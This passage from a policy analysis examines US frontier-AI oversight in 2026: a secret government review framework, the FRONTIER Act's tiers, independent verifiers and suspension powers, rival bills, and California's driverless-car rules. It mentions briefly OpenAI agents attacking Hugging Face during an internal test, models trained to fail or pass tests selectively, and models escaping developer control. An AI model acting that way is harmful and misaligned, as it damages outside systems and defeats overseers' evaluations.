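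### An unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials showed it to a select group of technology companies that month. They largely left out smaller firms and developers of open models (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The NSA's deputy director said his agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

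The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins can still share its model with foreign governments. The answer to the second question could affect AISI's tests of American models. The framework seems not to have been published by December.

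On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, auditors and board oversight. He then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and required it to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at the start of February 2027.

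The companies have since agreed that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies write those standards themselves. The Accord lets more people check a developer's work, but it does not set release stages or the thresholds for entering them.

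The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)). The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people quoted in the article thought closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

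### How much has to be secret

There are good reasons to keep part of the test classified. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to fail them, or to pass only those where passing helped the developer. Attackers could also learn from a detailed test of attacks on protected systems, and the test might reveal which flaws the NSA knows about. The agency knows more than any developer about what hostile governments can already do, which matters when judging how much a model would add to their abilities.

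The NSA has relevant expertise, but it also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so early access to the best hacking model is valuable to it for reasons unrelated to safety. It might designate a model as covered partly to get that access. A civilian agency would have less reason to do so, but it would probably need the NSA's help to design the test.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts both a security review before release and some classification of technical detail. But she wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides. She points out that export rules long stated openly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer had to be before controls applied, while the government's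 methods of assessment stayed classified.

What other AI testers do supports her. OpenAI publishes its definitions of High and Critical, and AISI publishes how models perform on its simulated network attack. Neither has to release enough detail for a developer to practice for the test. The NSA could announce that it covers models able to take over a defended corporate network without human help, and keep the networks it tests them on secret.

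De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. She suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. Like Heim and Koessler, she treats compute only as a first filter.

Publication has wide political support. On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, published their letter. In it, the groups ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that officials may withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. Unlike De Mooy, they don't ask for a deadline on each review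 or for written reasons.

They argue that secrecy favours the largest developers. A company that has seen the framework can plan its launch around it, while a smaller competitor may not know that its model is covered until an official contacts it. This seems to be their hardest point to answer, because the government has already shown the framework to some of the companies it expects to review. It may have to hide some things from foreign spies, but it can hardly need to hide from one American developer what it has shown to another.

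Secrecy about how partners are chosen is even harder to defend. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have approved access and notes that nobody has published the criteria for approval. Early access can be very valuable to a bank or a security company, and a rival that is left out has no published rule it can use to challenge the decision. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets one political party use a new model before an election and refuses the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but publishing the criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect without showing hackers how to attack a network.

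### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

De Mooy asks for a maximum length of review, after which the developer may release the model by default. If officials want to keep a restriction, they should have to name the law that allows it and give their grounds. Each review would end in one of five ways:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while the reviewers gather more evidence
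- a restriction under a named legal power

The developer would receive written reasons, with any secret passages removed, and could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

A default release could let a harmful model through if the agency is slow. Thirty days might not be enough to test capable models if several developers submitted them in the same month. De Mooy's option of a limited delay mostly deals with this, provided that the reviewers have to state what evidence they are waiting for. Without a deadline, the reviewers have little reason to hurry, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay.

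Written reasons would have been particularly useful in June. Anthropic believed officials had misunderstood an ordinary request to fix code, and it might have shown this quickly if it had received their evidence in writing. If the officials were right, other developers could have learned from the same document what to fix. In an emergency, the government could still act first and explain within a few days.

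Five senators raised many of these points in a letter to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, the legal powers behind them, and the appeal procedure. They were especially concerned that customers might switch to Chinese models if they couldn't predict whether an American one would stay available. An unpredictable review could then reduce safety, because the government can't switch off a Chinese model whose weights people have already downloaded.

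Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified process. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Both companies can afford lawyers and long reviews better than a start-up can, so their support doesn't show that such a process would suit everyone.

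Trump could publish the thresholds, the partner criteria and a timetable at any time by changing the framework. That wouldn't make them secure, because a later order could withdraw them, and the present order states that it gives nobody a right enforceable in court. The deadline in De Mooy's default release would mean little in law under a voluntary framework, because a developer may already release its model whenever it likes. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model on day 31 would have to use export controls or another statute written for a different purpose.

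## Federal bills and who may move the threshold

Several members of Congress have proposed giving the government an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write most of the detailed rules. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026.

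### How the FRONTIER Act divides the decisions

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its wording from SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and, with small changes, the definition of catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan added three tiers of developer, and a developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below:

- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or started to. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.
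- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must write and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO).

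The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's tiers depend on compute and money, and a model's abilities matter only when somebody assesses its risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, is mistaken in writing that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do.

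| Decision | Who makes it first | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold and size tiers | Congress | The Under Secretary can raise them, but only Congress can lower them |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Under Secretary | New regulation, after a review at least once a year |
| Which changes to a model need a new report | Under Secretary, within a definition in the bill | New regulation |
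| Risk thresholds | Each large developer | The developer changes them and publishes its reasons within 30 days if the change is significant |
| Benchmarks for judging safeguards | Each IVO, in a plan that the Under Secretary approves | The IVO updates them by the method in its plan |
| Suspension of a model | Secretary of Commerce | The order lapses unless the Secretary takes further steps |

The bill could lead to disputes over who sets the risk thresholds. It refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which is close to the language in California and New York. But the Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for every part of a framework, including its thresholds. An ambitious Under Secretary might use this power to require a threshold for automated network attacks, and perhaps to fix its level. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking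 authority "narrow", so the sponsors probably did not intend this. If Congress wants the agency to set capability thresholds, it should say so in the bill.

### Releasing the weights

The bill's definition of "substantial modification" comes close to a legal boundary between hosted access and downloadable weights, although the bill lists no release stages. The term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. The developer must publish a new report, with its risk assessments and their results, before or when it makes the change.

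Suppose a company already offers a model on its own servers and now wants to publish the weights. Under SB 53, it could argue that the model is unchanged and needs no new report. The FRONTIER Act rules out that argument, because a change in access can count as a modification even if the model's parameters stay the same. Treating the change this way is sensible, since the company can't take the weights back if it later discovers a problem.

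However, the bill sets no condition for crossing the boundary. The company must report what it found, but it doesn't have to show that the release is safe, and it can publish the report and the weights at the same time. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including after a substantial modification, but once the weights are released, anyone could have copied them before the assessment. Congress could turn this into a real stage boundary by requiring the report 30 days before the release and forbidding the release if an IVO finds the safeguards inadequate.

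The Under Secretary could add reporting points without another statute. Within 180 days of enactment, the office must write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. These could cover opening a model to the public after a period in which only 50 vetted companies had access, or removing refusals for a group of security firms, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The office could also revise the criteria when developers invent new forms of access. A developer would have to publish a new report for each change that meets the criteria, but the Under Secretary still couldn't make the developer pass a test first.

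The bill also makes some allowance for a partner stage. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can delay the public report until it deploys the model more openly, but it must give the Under Secretary the report no later than it gives partners the model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer that released a model to testers, then to confidential partners, then to the public would therefore have different reporting duties at each step, but it would choose the order and pace itself.

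### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, decide whether to raise them, and publish the reasons. Raising a threshold requires a regulation with public notice and comment, and the change can't take effect until 180 days after the office publishes the final rule.

The delay would give the public some warning before the law exempted more models. Letting the Under Secretary only raise thresholds is harder to defend, and it conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

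A simple calculation shows how quickly this could matter. If training becomes g times as efficient every year, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is

10^26 ÷ g^t

If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At sixfold a year, it will take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

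The leading models would mostly stay covered because their developers keep using more compute. The exempt models would be later ones that match an earlier frontier model with a fraction of the compute. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations two years from now would be exempt, although it would match one trained with about 8 × 10^26 today. Many such models could come from smaller companies, some of which may publish the weights.

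These rates are assumptions, and a gain on general benchmarks may not bring the same gain in hacking or biology. Some improvements also work only in very large training runs. An ability may be less dangerous after two years if defenders have used the time to fix the flaws it exploits, but the bill's exemption does not depend on whether they have.

Raising the threshold would widen the gap. Suppose the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 after two years of threefold annual gains, because too many ordinary models had passed 10^26. A model just below the new threshold could match one that would have needed about 9 × 10^27 operations two years earlier, or 90 times the original threshold.

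An agency with the power to lower the threshold could extend its authority to thousands of small developers that Congress never meant to regulate, and companies planning training runs would face more uncertainty. Congress could address both problems by setting a minimum, such as 10^25, and requiring long notice of any reduction. It could also copy the European Commission's power to designate individual models below the threshold, which would cover a dangerous small model without affecting every other model of its size. The FRONTIER Act includes neither these limits nor a power to designate individual models.

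### Two bills that leave the change to Congress

Two earlier Senate bills would have given an agency less power over the definition, but would not have limited it to raising the threshold. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it would forbid developers to deploy a covered system unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

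A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and then go to the president, like an ordinary bill. The department's proposal would give Congress an expert starting point, but the change could still take years. The Hawley-Blumenthal threshold stays the same unless Congress acts, whereas a new EU threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Legislatures often do nothing, so this difference may matter more than the quality of the agency's advice.

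The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 would have required recommendations to Congress every two years, much like the annual advice that California's Department of Technology must give under SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall ninefold between one set of recommendations and the next, before Congress had begun to debate a change. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not become law either.

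Raising the threshold to cover fewer models would be easier under the FRONTIER Act than under either bill, but lowering the Act's threshold would require a new statute.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the largest AI companies instead of individual models. They suggest a company's spending on AI research and development as one trigger. A spending test would exempt start-ups and university researchers. They think compute thresholds are becoming less reliable as developers find other ways to improve their models. They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works, including how it protects its weights and uses models internally, and that rules about individual models address these poorly.

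The Hugging Face attack supports their point about internal use, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a company test. A duty on the company could apply throughout development.

The size tests in the FRONTIER Act only partly follow this approach, because a company must meet the compute test first. A company that spent $20 billion but trained every model with less than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. Even a company in the highest tier needs a framework only for its frontier models, so the framework would not have to cover a smaller, more efficient model that was equally good at hacking.

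The size tests protect small firms as computing gets cheaper. A start-up that crosses 10^26 operations in 2029 would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but it would not need a framework, an auditor or an IVO until it met the higher tests for revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would therefore have less need to raise the compute threshold just to spare start-ups, which weakens one of the main reasons for allowing only increases.

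The tests also exempt some companies that are not small. A large frontier developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent $4 billion over three years and sold almost nothing would avoid the framework and the audits. Anthropic proposed a wider test in its policy framework of June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that test would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. Anthropic's test would cover the laboratory in this example, which seems right because a model can be dangerous even if it earns little money.

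Obernolte and Trahan also count spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion threshold. A company just below it could therefore move into a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly. Few companies are likely to be that close, but Congress could easily remove the problem by excluding that spending.

No size test would cover a dangerous model from a cheap training run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At the same prices, the 1.1 × 10^25 operations in the threefold example would cost about $8 million, and the 2.8 × 10^24 in the sixfold example about $2 million. A real project would also need staff and experiments, but the total could still be far below $1 billion. Congress could apply the duties to every model from a company that meets the size tests, and add a power to designate dangerous models from anyone else.

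### Competing verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The bill lets IVOs use different tests, and an IVO could add a harder hacking test without waiting for a federal regulation.

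Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model around the country, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Congress would set one public standard, licensed verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government would remove those whose work failed. Competition might help with problems like those Anterola and colleagues had with a single hacking benchmark. If one verifier overlooked the number of tokens a model could use, another might design a better test.

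One objection is that the developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold, and could switch to a more generous agency. The same could happen here without bribery, because verifiers would know which findings their customers preferred.

The bill contains some protection against this. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified fails to achieve adequate protection. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether the market was competitive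 and the verifiers independent.

But other parts of the bill weaken this accountability. An injured person could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction is therefore the loss of its licence. If only two IVOs had enough staff to assess the largest developers, the government could hesitate to revoke one's licence because the other might be unable to do all the work. The bill also forbids fees that depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but leaves the details of how IVOs are paid to regulation.

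It would be better if the Under Secretary assigned verifiers and paid them from a fee on developers. The bill already funds the registration of large developers with such a fee. Verifiers could still compete on the quality of their methods, but they would have less reason to please the companies they assess.

A further difficulty is that IVOs must judge whether a company has reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison of benefits and expected damage. It would fail a rule that capped the chance of such a disaster at one in a million, because 2% is 20,000 times that limit.

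Congress has chosen this balancing test but has not explained how to compare profits with deaths, or benefits to customers with harm to everyone else. In practice, verifiers would have to make those comparisons, using methods approved by the Under Secretary. Giving private organisations such a political judgement also raises constitutional questions. The division of labour would make more sense if Congress or the agency set a maximum level of risk and verifiers measured whether a company stayed below it.

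An IVO cannot block a release. It reports at least every six months, and a company that receives recommendations has 14 days to say what it will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate. The bill does not expressly require the company to carry them out. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps earlier.

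California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from private organisations that the Attorney General had approved. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The FRONTIER Act instead makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifiers. The federal approach is better for public safety in one respect, because a developer that would fail an assessment can't decline to have one.

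### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would allow the government to stop a model at any stage, including while its developer is still building it or using it internally. It works as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
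2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the evidence and show that it supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. This lasts 90 days and is renewable, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it when those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed.

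An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain people, uses or channels of access. The Secretary could therefore close a public service but let vetted security firms keep using the model, which would move it back to the partner stage. By default, an order would also cover later models that the developer trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by transferring the model's abilities to a smaller one. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison.

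Under these rules, Commerce would have had to act differently in June 2026 by telling Anthropic the basis for the suspension of Fable and Mythos and the conditions for ending it. But the bill would have given Anthropic little help from the courts. Except on constitutional claims, a court can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they could have ended without any ordinary judicial review.

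The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still try to attribute a restriction to another purpose, such as preventing technology from being diverted to a foreign country. A developer could challenge that explanation if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

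The trigger is also ambiguous. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable risk of serious harm. On a literal reading, any such risk that exists today might qualify, even if the harm would probably be years away. On a narrower reading, the harm itself must be close. Congress should settle this, because the first reading would give the Secretary a general power to halt releases, while the second would allow it only in emergencies.

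Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would have a judge decide whether to halt a model. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend one. The government would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call catastrophic. Outside evaluators would report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours.

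A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to favour a political ally or punish a company that has annoyed the White House. The developer could also answer the government's evidence before its model was suspended. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection after the June suspension, but so does every other developer. The main drawback is delay. Courts can issue temporary orders quickly, but officials with incomplete evidence might not persuade a judge before a developer publishes a model's weights. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

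The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead give the Department of Homeland Security power to order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to third parties. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing.

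Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Yet that attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so it might not have counted as an incident under the bill's definitions. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its emergency power covers internal use and applies even if the model has earned no money.

### Progress in Congress by December 2026

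The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It developed from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and then split into 11 bills so that fewer committees would consider each one. Saxena reports that in September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. There seems to be no report that the committee held one.

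Trahan has since started to revise the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her changes would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast reports that she published a summary on 19 November but had not yet released the bill text.

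Trahan's most important change for the threshold may be about state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Her change would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A state could then probably cover models below 10^26 operations, so the upward-only rule would do less damage. Under the original bill, a state that tried this could expect a lawsuit. The clause refers to any developer of an AI model, but the state might still argue that it doesn't reach these smaller models, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models.

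In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a different approach. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary could also send government auditors to test products, which would avoid the problem of developers paying their assessors. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". If the senators left the word undefined, officials and judges would have to develop the advancement criterion case by case, as courts would have done under SB 1047.

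On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate, asking Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced meets only some of these requests, since it requires audits but lets developers choose their own risk thresholds.

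On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate negotiations had stalled by 29 September. The three senators do not appear to have published bill text by December. In late November, Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

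Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that now has the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models but calls the timing uncertain under divided government.

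President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested to Reuters that he would not sign a new regulatory bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, an override would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill that only Democrats supported would not survive a veto, so Trahan has a practical reason to keep Obernolte's support.

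## Standards bodies in driverless cars and European AI law

Legislators who do not want to write technical definitions themselves can borrow them from a standards body. California has done this for driverless cars, which by law must go through a series of stages before entering commercial service. The European Union went further with AI by asking standards bodies to write detailed requirements for its AI Act. It then postponed part of the Act, largely because the standards were not ready.

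### How California divides the work

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a standard, J3016, that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined set of conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

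California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses the J3016 levels of driving automation to decide which cars its rules cover. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies to Levels 3, 4 and 5, so an ordinary driver-assistance system needs no permit. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV justified relying on J3016 by calling it "the leading standards document for driving automation systems".

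J3016 contains no release stages. The DMV wrote those itself, under powers the legislature first granted in 2012. A company needs a separate permit for each of three stages: testing with a trained driver in the seat, testing with the seat empty, and commercial deployment.

The manufacturer defines the conditions in which its car may drive, known as the operational design domain. One manufacturer might apply to drive in a few districts on dry days, and another to cover a whole city at night. Each manufacturer must certify that its deployed cars cannot drive themselves outside its chosen domain.

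SAE's levels set the threshold for which cars are covered, the DMV sets the stages and the criteria for advancing, and the manufacturer decides how much permission to request. This division is sensible because the manufacturer knows best where its car works but can't approve its own request.

### From a safety driver to an empty seat

The DMV adopted the latest version of its rules on 28 April 2026, opening the system to heavy trucks for the first time. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete a set number of miles at each testing stage. The table gives the distances for vehicles that will drive without anyone in the driver's seat.

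| Step | Ordinary car | Heavy truck |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Before commercial deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Before a major change to a deployment permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

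These distances can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. A car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would still have about a 99% chance of covering 100,000 miles without killing anyone. The mileage is better at revealing frequent faults, such as braking sharply for no reason or getting stuck in traffic. Companies must report hard braking, system failures and collisions when they apply to move forward. A fixed number of tests on an AI model could likewise expose common failures but would provide little evidence about rare disasters.

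The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, including cybersecurity, maintenance, and what happens when the car needs help from a remote worker. The DMV itself assesses the argument and may consult outside experts.

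California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the final test for deployment. The DMV must approve a complete application if it is satisfied, based on the company's testing, that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". A company also cannot deploy driverless cars until 30 days after the DMV gives public notice.

California's driverless car rules never define "unreasonable risk", as Covington points out. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used the same phrase but let the developer judge first whether a risk was unreasonable. Under the car rules, a public agency, the DMV, makes that judgement before a car moves to the next stage. A company still can't predict exactly what will satisfy the DMV, but it can ask, and the public isn't exposed to the car at the next stage in the meantime.

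The DMV also reviews changes after deployment. A company must get an amended permit before it enters a new area, drives on a new type of road, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or makes any of four other kinds of change. It must first update its safety case and drive the extra test miles. For a comparable change to an AI model, such as publishing its weights, the FRONTIER Act would require only a report.

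In California, a driverless car stays at its current stage until the DMV approves the next one, and an application expires if the company has not corrected its deficiencies within a year. Michelle De Mooy proposes the opposite default for AI models, which would be released automatically if a review ran late.

### Cruise goes back a stage

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

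The crash happened on 2 October, and on 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video that included the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

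Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV in effect moved it back to the first stage. The department did this in 22 days without needing a new law or a numerical threshold. It could also rely on the order because Cruise controlled all its cars and could take them off the road. An AI developer can likewise withdraw a hosted model, but not weights that others have downloaded.

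The case also showed how much a regulator depends on the company's evidence. A company that expects to lose its permit over bad news has a reason to leave that news out. The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend a deployment permit immediately if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, and this threat may matter more than a fine to a company whose whole business depends on the permit.

The new rules also give the DMV milder options. It can reduce the size of a company's fleet, shrink the area or the hours in which its cars may drive, or require a person in the car again. It can impose these limits at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. This definition is much clearer than the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the DMV immediately restricts a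 company's deployment permit, the company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the restriction stays in force while it waits.

### Levels that nobody wrote as law

SAE wrote J3016 as a classification to give engineers a shared vocabulary. It imposes no requirements on how well a system drives. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, has long warned against treating it as a safety standard. A car that crashes often can still be Level 4, and a slow shuttle on a private campus can have the same level as a taxi crossing San Francisco at night.

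The levels also depend heavily on what the manufacturer intends. If the manufacturer says a person must supervise the car at all times, the system is Level 2, even if it can handle whole journeys and drivers tend to stop paying attention. For years Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving software was Level 2, so customers could use unfinished versions on public roads without Tesla having a testing permit. A coverage threshold that depends on a company's own description gives the company an incentive to understate what its product can do.

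The DMV's 2026 definition partly addresses this by covering any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. The department may consider any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. The manufacturer's label therefore no longer determines whether a car qualifies, although the DMV would still have to be willing to challenge that label.

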